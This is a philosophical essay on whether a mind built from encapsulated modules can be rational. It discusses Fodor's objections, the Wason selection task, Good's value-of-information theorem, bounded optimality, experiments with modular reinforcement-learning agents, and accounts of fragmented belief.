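Carruthers argues that language extends the range of thoughts a modular mind can have. The language faculty, itself a module in his view, can join the outputs of different modules in one sentence. Suppose one module supplies the thought that a cousin owns a boat, and another the thought that an island lies across the bay. Language can combine them into the idea of borrowing the boat to reach the island. The thinker hears this sentence in inner speech, which *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) defines as the silent conversation with the self that many people report. The sentence then becomes available to all the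 conceptual modules, and one of them may add that the cousin is still angry about the last time the thinker borrowed the boat. A further component makes up new sentences from loose analogies and past associations, which lets the thinker consider possibilities that no single module would produce.

People also reason about which goals to pursue. Carruthers suggests that they do this in language by restating a desire as a description, such as "getting this job would be good". The conclusion is then only a belief about what would be best, and something must turn it into action. He proposes an innate desire to do what one judges best, which is sometimes weaker than other desires. That would explain weakness of will, in which a person judges one course best but takes another. A modular agent could therefore combine its information successfully and still fail to act on the result.

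The hardest part of the account is how the thinker decides which sentences to believe. Carruthers suggests that people judge their own inner speech by the standards they apply to what others tell them, preferring sentences that are consistent, simple and unifying. But these are among the properties Fodor called Quinean, because they depend on the whole body of belief. Comparing a sentence only with the few beliefs that happen to be active is tractable but may miss a conflict with the rest, while comparing it with all of them brings back Fodor's problem of intractability. Carruthers calls his proposal only a sketch and admits that he has yet to show that even the simple module is tractable.

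### How information finds the right module

Fodor had a further objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the input problem. Suppose a mind has one module for triangles and another for squares. Some mechanism has to tell the shapes apart and send each to the right module. That mechanism must accept both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves. Adding another module to sort the mechanism's inputs only moves the problem back a stage. The sorting looks much harder for a module that handles social exchange, since almost anything a person knows could help to show that a remark is really an offer. Fodor concluded that a mind cannot consist of specialised modules alone.

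Barrett and Kurzban answer with an idea that Barrett took from biochemistry. Many kinds of enzymes float in the same pool of molecules, and each binds only to those that fit its shape, without anything sorting the molecules first. Modules could likewise share a pool of representations, each processing only those with the right form. Eyes and ears work like this, since both are exposed to light and sound, and no device has to send the light to the eyes.

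Sperber offers another answer by distinguishing a mechanism's inputs from its database. Even if some mechanism must accept every kind of input, it need not consult everything the agent knows. His example is a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "P" and "if P, then Q" and adds the belief that Q. It works on beliefs about any subject but has no database, and it would add Q even if the agent had excellent evidence that Q was false. Fodor counts such a device as unencapsulated, whereas Sperber calls it a cognitive reflex. Sperber's description seems to fit Fodor's own account of encapsulation better, so the need for a general sorter would not by itself prove that the sorter must be unencapsulated. Fodor still has a strong case wherever correct sorting depends on background knowledge.

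Barrett's solution also has a drawback, because modules that recognise inputs by their form will ignore useful information that arrives in the wrong form. *Rethinking Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, describes an experiment that may show this. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave students a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. They asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 3 of 25 students got it right. When another group of 50 received the problem in whole numbers of people and had to answer in whole numbers too, 38 got it right. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have a mechanism for such reasoning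 that accepts frequencies but not percentages. But other experiments reported in the same paper have found errors about probability even with frequencies, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

A recent computer model fits Fodor's view better. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model retrieves the considerations relevant to a question and builds a small probabilistic program from them. The program then reasons coherently about those considerations alone. On a set of stories about sporting contests, the system matched people's judgements better than the language model did by itself. The reasoning is local, but the language model can draw on everything it has learned when it selects what to reason about. The system shows that a narrow reasoner can deal with open-ended questions when it has a broad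 selector, but it doesn't show whether a collection of narrow selectors would do as well.

In *Framing the web*, Stephens (2014) defends a fully modular account of belief revision, arguing that modules and heuristics together can approximate the global revision that rationality seems to demand. The process would finish, but Stephens accepts that some beliefs would be practically impossible to revise and some inconsistencies impossible to remove. Stephens thinks research on distorted memories and delusions confirms this, and concludes that philosophers should expect less of rational believers.

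### The selection task

The best-known human evidence for modules in reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides include an E, a 4 and a 5. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. Participants must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is false. The answer is the E and the 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Most people choose the E, but a large majority leave out the 4. Many also choose the 5, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back.

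In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked participants to check whether anyone was breaking a minimum-age law for drinking beer. The right choices were the beer drinker and the person below the legal age. Samuels and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of college students solve this version, against 25 per cent for the version with letters and numbers, which has the same logic.

Cosmides and Tooby explain the difference by evolution. Our ancestors gained by exchanging favours, but only if they could avoid people who took favours and gave nothing back. Natural selection might therefore have produced a module for detecting cheats, which responds when someone takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. The age rule, unlike the rule about vowels, sets a requirement for a benefit.

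A later experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug separates cheating from rule-breaking. Their rule, as Barrett and Kurzban simplify it, was that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Participants who took the worker's side tended to look for long-serving employees who had no pension. Those who took the employer's side tended to look for pensioners who had not worked long enough, although such people do not break the rule as stated. A general ability to test "if" statements would not produce this pattern. But the process that does produce it need not be encapsulated or innate, because a person who has learned how bargains work might also check for cheating that would hurt their own side.

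Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a rival explanation of the task in 1995, based on relevance. They argued that success depends on which inferences the wording and context make worth drawing. The rule about letters draws attention to vowels and odd numbers, so many people check those. In the bar version, the case that obviously matters is an under-age person with a beer, so the right cards stand out. Sperber reports that by changing the context, he and his colleagues could get people to interpret the same conditional premises differently and draw different conclusions. If so, we don't need a special module for detecting cheats to explain the difference between the two versions. Sperber still takes the experiments to illustrate his own kind of modularity, in which several procedures compete and context favours one of them.

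Evidence from patients hasn't settled whether people have a cheat-detection module. Advocates of such a module have pointed to patients who seem to have lost the ability to reason about social exchange. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these patients have also lost other social abilities, which suggests damage to something broader.

Whichever explanation is right, the selection task is evidence against the idea that people freely apply any method of reasoning they have to any subject. If the two groups of students were comparable, at least half of all students could solve the problem about beer but would fail the one about letters. But the task gives people one short problem at a time and records their choice of cards, so it doesn't test whether they could use the same method on both problems after noticing the similarity, or whether inner speech would help them notice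 it.

Barrett and Kurzban describe another experiment that comes closer to testing the whole agent. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces. People were reluctant to eat it, even though they knew it was fudge. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich objected that people would eat it for a fairly small payment, so their disgust could not be cut off from everything else. Barrett and Kurzban reply that nobody would need to be paid if the knowledge had reached the system that produces disgust. The system can be encapsulated while the person weighs its output against the money. Someone who takes the payment and eats the fudge has acted on the knowledge despite the disgust.

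## The view that ignoring information can be the best policy for a limited agent

Sperber and Carruthers try to explain how a modular mind could combine what its parts know. Another reply to Fodor is that an agent may do better by ignoring some of what it knows. This conflicts with the principle of total evidence, which says that people should condition their degrees of belief on all the evidence they have (Schurz, *The requirement of total evidence*). An encapsulated module cannot follow this principle when relevant evidence is elsewhere in the agent.

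### Why free information should not hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good defended the principle by appeal to expected utility. Suppose an agent can either choose between several acts now, or first learn the answer to some question, with no loss of utility from the learning itself, and then choose. Good proved that learning first never has the lower expected utility, provided the agent is a single maximiser of expected utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved that such learning is beneficial in expectation, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

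The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through it step by step. Let $Cr(E_k)$ be the agent's probability that the answer is $E_k$, and let $EU(A_j/E_k)$ be the expected utility of act $A_j$ if that is the answer. An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all the possible answers:

$$EU(\text{now}) = \max_j \sum_k Cr(E_k)\,EU(A_j/E_k)$$

An agent that learns first can choose a different act for each answer:

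$$EU(\text{learn}) = \sum_k Cr(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j/E_k)$$

For every answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as an act fixed in advance, so the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer cannot be lower than that of choosing before. The two are equal if the same act is best whatever the answer is.

The theorem assumes that the information is free and that learning it does not change what the acts would lead to. The possible answers must exclude one another and cover everything the agent might learn. The agent must also keep maximising the same utility and update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that the answer was true. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

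Schwarz shows that the theorem can fail in quite ordinary situations. A reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography may sensibly refuse a free plot summary, since knowing the villain would spoil the novel. A stranger case involves a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would pick without any clue, and puts a dollar in that one. If you simply pick a box, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that you think is 90 per cent likely to name the right box, you will follow the note and can expect only 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory here, which rates an act by what it would bring about.)

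Good's argument assumes that whoever chooses after learning will maximise the same utility, and this is the assumption a modular agent is most likely to violate. For the bunny with food to the east and a wolf nearby, going east was worth 0.4 and going west 0.5. If neither module knows about the food, AvoidWolf determines the choice and the bunny goes west. If FindFood then learns of the food and outvotes AvoidWolf, the bunny goes east, and free, true information has lowered its utility by 0.1. This doesn't refute Good, because a bunny that lets FindFood decide is not maximising the utility of the whole.

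### When information has a price

Suppose the whole agent has a single utility function, but consulting another module takes time or energy. An act has a utility of 10 or −10 with equal chance, and the alternative has a utility of 0. The module that makes the decision can't tell which outcome the act will have, but another module has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time.

Without the signal, both options have an expected utility of 0. With it, the agent acts when the signal is good and takes the alternative when it is bad. A good signal comes up half the time, so the expected utility is

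$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10) + 0.5 \times 0 = 3$$

The signal adds 3 units of utility per decision. If consulting the other module uses up 2 units, a barrier that prevents consultation leaves the agent 1 unit worse off per decision. If consulting uses up 4 units, the agent is 1 unit better off with the barrier.

The signal's value also depends on what the deciding module already knows. If the module is 90 per cent sure that the act will pay 10, a bad signal lowers that probability only to about 69 per cent. The agent should still act, so the signal is worth nothing. In this example, the signal has value only when the module's probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. A well-informed module can therefore go without a lot of relevant evidence at no loss.

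Partial information can also provide more value per bit than complete information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* defines the best expected utility a learner can achieve if it can take in at most $R$ bits of information about its environment. In our example, a perfect signal would carry one bit and be worth 5. The 80 per cent signal carries only about 0.28 bits but is worth 3, so a learner may reasonably stop there if its effort grows in proportion to the number of bits it takes in.

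Never consulting the other module can be the agent's best policy even when the signal would sometimes be worth the effort, because working out when to consult also takes effort. Suppose that consulting lowers the agent's utility by 2, and that the signal raises it by 3 in half of the agent's decisions and has no effect in the rest. If the agent always consults, it loses 0.5 per decision on average. If it consults only when the signal is useful, it gains 0.5 on average, but if telling the two kinds of decision apart lowers its utility by 0.6 each time, it loses 0.1 overall. Never consulting leaves its utility unchanged, which makes it the best of the three policies.

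Even an agent with all the relevant information in one place has to compute what to do with it. Good proved his theorem within Leonard Savage's decision theory, which *Uncertainty and computational complexity* argues is computationally intractable. The paper recommends that future models require only calculations that the decision-maker can carry out.

### Judging programs instead of acts

In 1971 Good proposed type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent on deliberation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that choosing the best way to deliberate about each decision is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem. They propose judging the agent's program over all the situations the agent will face, since the program is what designers control.

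Their definition starts with a machine $M$ and the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that it can run. There is also a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible environments, each with a probability, and a utility function over the histories that may unfold in them. When $M$ runs a program $l$, it produces a stream of actions, some of them blank because the program is still computing. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of the histories that result. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

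$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, has to respond to what it perceives in the best possible way, whether or not any program could produce the responses in time. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets the standard for a limited agent, though nobody may know which.

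This standard, like Doyle's implicit rationality, depends only on what an agent does, so an agent made of encapsulated modules could meet it. It also gives us a way to avoid Doyle's dilemma, because we can ask whether a different program would do better on the same machine without first saying what the whole agent believes.

### What the mail sorter shows

Russell and Subramanian prove their main results for a simple kind of agent, which they illustrate with a machine that reads postcodes on letters. The agent runs several decision procedures one after another. When the next letter arrives, it acts on the recommendation of the best procedure that has finished.

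In one numerical example, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time 30 per cent of the time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and gives 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also gives 0.25. No other program made of these procedures does better, so a bounded-optimal agent gains nothing from having the most accurate one.

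They then simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, in which slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks achieved about 7 per cent more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also held up when letters arrived at more irregular intervals, because the agent usually had some answer ready. Using several networks helped because the time available was uncertain. When the deadline is known in advance, the best single procedure that fits is always enough.

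The mail sorter is weaker evidence about encapsulation. Each network reads the same image and serves the same goal, so no network lacks information that another has. The example instead supports the more general idea that a good design may leave some of the agent's resources idle.

One of Russell and Subramanian's theorems does derive a good whole from good parts. Suppose that each procedure comes from a learning algorithm that gets within $\epsilon$ of the best procedure with the same running time, and that the agent's estimate of each procedure's quality is off by at most $\epsilon_q$. The assembled agent then falls short of the optimum by no more than

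$$\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

with high probability. If the procedures are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates within 0.01, the whole loses at most 0.04. The errors do not pile up as the agent gains more procedures, because it acts on only one recommendation at a time.

This depends on the procedures working separately. If one uses another's output, the designer must also decide how to divide the running time between them. Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell showed how to do this efficiently when the connections between the procedures form a tree in which no procedure has too many branches. But the result is only the best combination of the given procedures, and a different set, or a program that isn't divided into procedures, might do better. The theorems also assume that every procedure is rated by the same utility function, so they do not cover subagents such as FindFood and AvoidWolf,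 which have different ones.

### Conflict in a brain built for one purpose

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system with a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. They conclude that conflict can arise inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. An animal's inner conflicts therefore don't prove that it is poorly adapted.

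A limit could have this effect on the bunny. If its memory holds only 6,000 table entries, the two modules' 5,000 will fit but the undivided learner's 62,500 will not. Conflicting modules may then be the best program available, though an undivided learner with a coarser map might also fit and do better. Livnat and Pippenger's claim is likewise about what *can* be optimal, so it removes an objection to inner conflict without showing that conflict is usually a good sign.

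### Learners with a separate module for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs directly. Its simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The animal has an internal level for each resource, such as water or sugar. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and drops by 0.004 with every step. If the animal stays where one resource is plentiful, the other three levels run down. It has 30,000 steps to learn, with no resets.

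One version of the animal had a single neural network and a single reward, based on how far all four levels were from their targets. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for just one level. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Each of the four networks learned Q-values, which are estimates of the total discounted reward from taking an action and following a given policy afterwards. The arbitrator added up the Q-values for each action and usually chose the action with the highest sum.

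The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular animal matched or beat the best single-network animals with only about 1 per cent of its moves random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's moves serve as exploration for the others. When the thirst module is in control, for instance, the animal goes to places that the hunger module would not have chosen, and the hunger module learns what is there.

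Halfway through another experiment, they fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither version had encountered before. Averaged over 50 runs, the single-network animal lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular animal kept them steady. A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in exploration and in changing environments, and found that modular agents still coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

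These experiments support a division of goals more than a division of knowledge. In the 2022 design, every module received the full view of the surroundings and all four internal levels, so the animal had subagents but little encapsulation. The two versions also differed in their rewards. Suppose one level moves from 2 units off target to 1 while the others stay 4 units off. By the published formulas, the module for that level receives a reward of 3, but the single network receives about 0.27, because the larger deviations dominate its combined measure. Part of the modular animal's advantage may therefore come from clearer rewards, which a designer could also give to a single network.

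The way the arbitrator combines the modules is also flawed. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, describe a two-step choice between paths that lead to different juices. The true values of going left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but when separate modules learn their Q-values and the agent adds them with equal weights, both paths get a value of 5. The error arises because each module scores the first step as if it would also control the second. Russell and Zimdars rule out this case by requiring each subagent to learn from what the whole agent actually does. Mahajan and Seymour instead add a penalty for departing from default behavior. With a suitable rule for combining the modules' values, the agent then gets the best policy, though for a goal that includes the penalty.

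Other researchers have since reported advantages for modular designs in different tasks. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, tested simulated agents that had to look for food while avoiding a predator. The modular controller's average score was −2,799, against −3,778 for a centralised network with memory and −4,728 for one without. But each controller was run only six times, and the modular scores varied by about 964, so the lead over the network with memory is uncertain. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), each objective has its own selfish policy, which bids for control based on the objective's urgency. This system scored much higher than undivided policies did, and it can take on new objectives while in use.

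*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* tested whether such results were due to too little training of the undivided agents by giving them ten times as much. They improved, but still did worse than modular agents on navigation tasks that neither had practised. The modular agents had been quicker to learn whether to rely on their current observations or their own predictions of where they were. So in this case the modular design made better use of the available information.

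None of these experiments shows that a modular program is bounded-optimal, because they compare only the programs that a particular training method found. The method might have missed a better undivided program. But if an agent has to learn its program from limited experience, a design that is easier to learn has an advantage, and this should count when judging designs for such an agent.

### Whether this changes the standard

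A defender of Fodor can accept all of this and reply that it answers a different question. Fodor asked whether an encapsulated agent can form its beliefs using everything relevant that it knows, while Russell and Subramanian ask whether the same machine could run a better program. They explicitly offer their standard as a replacement because, they argue, no real agent can meet the old one. In the signal example with a price of 4, the agent is right not to consult the other module, but it still gives the act an even chance when information in that module would support a probability of 80 or 20 per cent. A good policy can therefore leave an agent with poorly supported beliefs, whether or not the agent is to blame for them.

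The objection can be taken further. Bounded optimality is relative to a machine, so it may seem that almost any design is optimal on some machine. This is plainly true in the limiting case. If a machine can run only one program, which always moves the bunny east, that program is the best one it can run. If every agent counted as rational in this way, the theory would be useless as an account of rationality.

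But once the machine, the environment and the utility function are specified, most programs fail to meet the standard. The mail sorter that inspired Russell and Subramanian's example ran a single network, and in their simulation a single network performed worse than the same hardware could. They also offer a weaker standard that depends less on the details of the machine. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, $l$ running on a machine $k$ times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. A program fails this test if the speed-up it needs grows without limit as its environment becomes more complex.

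We can't explain why an agent ignores a useful signal by inferring from its behaviour that consulting the signal must lower its utility by more than 3, because we could say the same of any agent. We need separate evidence of that loss, such as a measurement of how long the consultation takes.

Defenders of bounded optimality also tend to treat an agent's limits as fixed. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* points out that agents can often reduce their limits by learning, and that the later benefit may justify an initial loss. Suppose the effort of consulting the other module lowers the agent's utility by 4 at first, but by only 1 after ten attempts. The agent has a net loss of 1 on each of the ten attempts and a net gain of 2 on every decision after that, so it breaks even at the fifteenth decision. It should therefore start consulting at once if it faces hundreds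 of such decisions, but not if it faces only a dozen.

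## Whether an agent is irrational for missing what another part of it knows

Even when a module does best not to consult the rest of the agent, it may produce a belief that the agent has good reason to reject. In Jenkin's example of the frowning friend, you automatically believe that she is angry, even though you know she has a headache. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a similar lapse in someone whose television goes dark in a power cut and who goes upstairs to use the computer instead. When the computer doesn't start, they may slap their forehead, because they knew all along that it needed electricity. A moment's thought would have prevented that mistake. It is less clear that you could have avoided believing your friend was angry, since the system that reads emotions from faces is encapsulated. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief is irrational.

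### Three verdicts on one belief

Jenkin starts from the principle that a belief is irrational to some degree if it doesn't respond to all of the agent's relevant reasons. A reason is relevant if it bears on whether the belief is true. An agent possesses a reason if some part of its mind can use the reason to guide inferences or actions, so you possess the reason about the headache even though your emotion reader can't use it. By this test, the bunny also possesses the wolf's position as a reason, because the position guides its moves through AvoidWolf. Jenkin allows exceptions for reasons that are too complicated for any human mind to grasp, and for reasons that the agent misses because something more important has taken up all its attention.

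The disagreement is over whether encapsulation is a further exception. According to the view Jenkin calls Lenience, it is, and your belief that your friend is angry is not irrational at all. According to Austerity, the belief is just as irrational as it would be if you had ignored the headache out of laziness. Jenkin defends a view in between, Architectural Sensitivity, according to which the belief is irrational, but the more encapsulated the system that produced it, the less irrational it is.

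An important argument for Lenience relies on a principle that goes back to Kant, that "ought" implies "can".

1. If a belief ought to respond to a reason, then it can respond to it.
2. When encapsulation separates a belief from a reason, the belief can't respond to it.
3. So it is not the case that the belief ought to respond to that reason.

Jenkin disputes step 2 because information can cross most barriers in the mind, given time. After years of play, chess masters see at a glance that they can castle (move the king and a rook together), so their knowledge of the rules has gradually shaped what they see. She imagines an amateur who also knows the rules and has played long enough to learn to see this, but who looks at a board where castling is possible, sees no chance to castle and automatically believes there is none. Jenkin finds this belief irrational, even though the player's visual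 system can't consult the rules during a glance. Anxious feelings likewise resist argument in the moment but may change with therapy.

This is a good reply to the claim that encapsulation always excuses a belief, but it concedes something to Lenience, because Jenkin accepts that a belief from a perfectly encapsulated system would not be irrational. (On the view Grace Helton presented at the Minds Online conference, a state that the thinker could never revise in response to evidence isn't even a belief.) A defender of Lenience could also say that the amateur's fault lies in years of poor practice, and that on the day of the game the player could not have seen the board differently.

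Austerity seems too harsh in other cases. A stick standing in water looks bent, and Jenkin thinks you automatically believe for a moment that it is, even if you understand refraction. That hardly seems irrational. She also compares two employees with excellent reviews. One knows that she is doing well but can't stop feeling inadequate. The other feels relaxed but firmly believes that the company is about to fire him. Austerity gives us no ground for judging them differently, yet his belief seems more irrational than her feelings. A demand for coherence doesn't explain the difference either, because each has a belief that clashes with an emotion. Jenkin's explanation is that emotion is more encapsulated than ordinary belief.

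Jenkin states her view by saying that irrationality is "inversely proportional" to encapsulation. Taken literally, that can't be right, because an inverse proportion never reaches zero, and she says that perfect encapsulation removes the irrationality completely. A formula that fits her verdicts better is

$$I = s\,(1 - e)$$

where $e$ runs from 0 for an open system to 1 for a completely encapsulated one, and $s$ is how irrational the belief would be if nothing kept the reason out. If $s$ is 1, a belief from a system with an $e$ of 0.2 has an irrationality of 0.8, and one from a system with an $e$ of 0.9 has an irrationality of 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative. Jenkin lists several things that affect how encapsulated a system is, including how fast and how often it gets information from outside, but nobody has an agreed way of adding them up.

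It is also not obvious that we should measure the openness of a whole system. Vision produces both the belief that the stick is bent and the amateur's belief that castling is impossible. Jenkin judges the amateur more harshly because vision is more open over years than in an instant. But if no amount of practice would make the stick look straight, the difference seems to be whether a particular piece of knowledge could have reached vision, not how open vision is in general. This makes irrationality look like a matter of control, which Jenkin denies. She points out that we can control what we see by closing our eyes, although vision is encapsulated, and that stereotypes can influence our inferences against our will, although inference is not encapsulated.

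Jenkin's evidence consists of intuitions about cases, and she accepts that they may not match what rationality requires. They give more support to the claim that encapsulation makes some difference than to any exact rule about how much.

### Coherence within fragments and across them

A belief can also be at fault because it conflicts with another belief. David Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could go on believing all three as long as he used them in different situations. When he put them together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest. Jenkin finds two faults here, that Lewis's beliefs were incoherent and that he neglected his reasons. If he had changed his mind on a whim and happened to hit on the right directions,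 he would have corrected only the first.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a mind like this with an access table, which lists what information the agent can immediately use for each purpose. In their example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say.

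| Purpose | Information that Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Giving the apartment when he hears the name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Giving the name when he hears the apartment | Nothing relevant |

If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. An access table also eases Doyle's worry that a divided system usually has no unique overall state, because the table describes the whole agent without requiring its parts to agree. A row records what the agent can use, whatever mechanism makes it available, and Elga and Rayo don't claim that the rows correspond to modules.

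In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn the table into a decision theory. Each row has a probability function $P_c$ that obeys the usual axioms, and an agent in situation $c$ should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to $P_c$. The functions in different rows may disagree. Elga and Rayo want a standard that ordinary people can meet. In their example, John Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before Moriarty sets off a bomb, and he could read the answer on a note. Standard theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and implies that he would gain nothing by reading the note.

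One might instead keep a single function $q$ and require only that it respect obvious implications, so that nobody may be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But suppose that $A_1$ obviously implies $A_2$, that $A_2$ obviously implies $A_3$, and so on up to $A_n$. A function that respects every step must satisfy

$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n)$$

It therefore also respects the implication from $A_1$ to $A_n$, even if only an expert could see it. An agent with several functions can be logically competent in each situation without knowing all of logic.

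Elga and Rayo therefore require each row to be coherent but don't require the rows to cohere with one another. Jenkin counts Cherniak and Yalcin on the same side. Cherniak's reason is that people need relevant memories quickly, so they rely on a small short-term store that they can search and check for consistency without going through everything they remember.

Lai (2025) argues in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* that consistency across the whole belief system is not a norm for ordinary people. Lai imagines a historian, Anna, who believes every claim in her book but also believes, modestly, that the book contains at least one false claim. These beliefs can't all be true. According to Lai, the demand for overall consistency applies only to people with unified belief systems, and Anna doesn't have one. This doesn't seem to follow, because people fall short of many standards that still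 apply to them. Anna's beliefs might still be better if they fitted together, even though they are divided.

Jenkin places Davidson and Stalnaker, who require coherence across the whole mind, on the other side. She attributes a related view, close to Austerity, to Cristina Borgoni. O'Brien explains in *Gullible Yet Intelligible* (2006) that Davidson thought we can interpret people as thinkers only if a good proportion of their beliefs are rational, and that rationality entails logical consistency. O'Brien objects by imagining a community whose members feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them. They constantly contradict themselves, yet we can understand them. The example suggests that inconsistent people can be intelligible, but not that they are rational.

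Stalnaker's position is harder to classify. Elga and Rayo quote a passage in which he allows that all his actions may be rational even if "no single conception of the way things are" guides them all. This is compatible with requiring coherence across the whole mind only if a person can act rationally while their beliefs, taken together, are not coherent.

If coherence matters only within fragments, it may be too easy to achieve, since two contradictory beliefs can each be assigned to a separate fragment. The philosopher Hana Möller Kalpak warns that, without added constraints, Yalcin's model may count too many beliefs as rational, including delusions. Elga and Rayo limit the number of fragments by requiring the rows of a table to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of what the agent does. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, tie fragments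 to how the mind stores information. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that philosophers' usual talk of fragments doesn't pick out anything psychologically real. This objection is weaker for an engineered agent like the bunny, whose designers know exactly what each module can take in.

In practice the two sides differ less than they seem to. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality requires ordinary people to think often in ways that make their minds more unified. A philosopher writing on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020) proposes that when a person detects a conflict, they come under pressure to restore coherence, for example by giving up one of two conflicting beliefs. Lewis met this demand, but a person who never looks for conflicts would meet it too, so we still need an account of how hard to look.

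Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that a divided mind can be better than a unified one. An agent that can't help forming some of its beliefs unreliably may do well to stop them from spreading, so that at least one part of it still has the truth. If your mind were fully unified, the automatic belief that your friend is angry might displace what you know about her headache and lead you to conclude that you had offended her.

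### Judging a belief, an agent or a design

We may call a belief irrational because it fits badly with what the agent knows. We may call the agent irrational because it made poor use of the information it could reach, or because it ignored a conflict it had noticed. An engineer who criticises the agent's design means that a different design would have worked better. This last criticism applies the standard of bounded optimality.

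The belief that your friend is angry fits badly with what you know. But you may still have acted well if you caught the mistake and asked how her head was. And a quick emotion reader that doesn't consult memory may be good for a brain to have if consulting memory would usually take too long. Jenkin limits her thesis to beliefs for a related reason. She notes that an agent's rationality may also depend on how well it monitors and trains the mechanisms that give it reasons.

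An agent can also be badly designed even when its beliefs are good. Egan imagines knowing the layout of both Baltimore and New Brunswick. While you drive around Baltimore, it does no harm if you can't access what you know about New Brunswick, but it would be a serious problem if you could access only that. Your beliefs about both cities might still be true and well supported, and you might use the ones you could access as well as anyone could. Egan isn't sure whether to call this a failure of rationality, but it is certainly a flaw in the design.

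Much of the disagreement between Lenience and Austerity then disappears. The principle that "ought" implies "can" limits what we may blame you for, but it doesn't make your belief fit your evidence. Lenience can therefore be correct as a judgment of you, and Austerity as a judgment of your belief. Fodor's ideal and bounded optimality don't conflict either, because the first is a standard for beliefs and the second is a standard for designs. The dispute about the disgusting fudge was also about two things, the system that produces disgust and the whole person.

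Jenkin's view also looks odd if we mistake it for advice to designers. Suppose FindFood could get some information about the wolf, and an engineer sealed FindFood off from it completely, raising $e$ from 0.5 to 1. By the formula above, the irrationality of FindFood's mistaken belief that the step east is safe would fall from half its maximum to zero, but the bunny would be no safer, and probably less safe.

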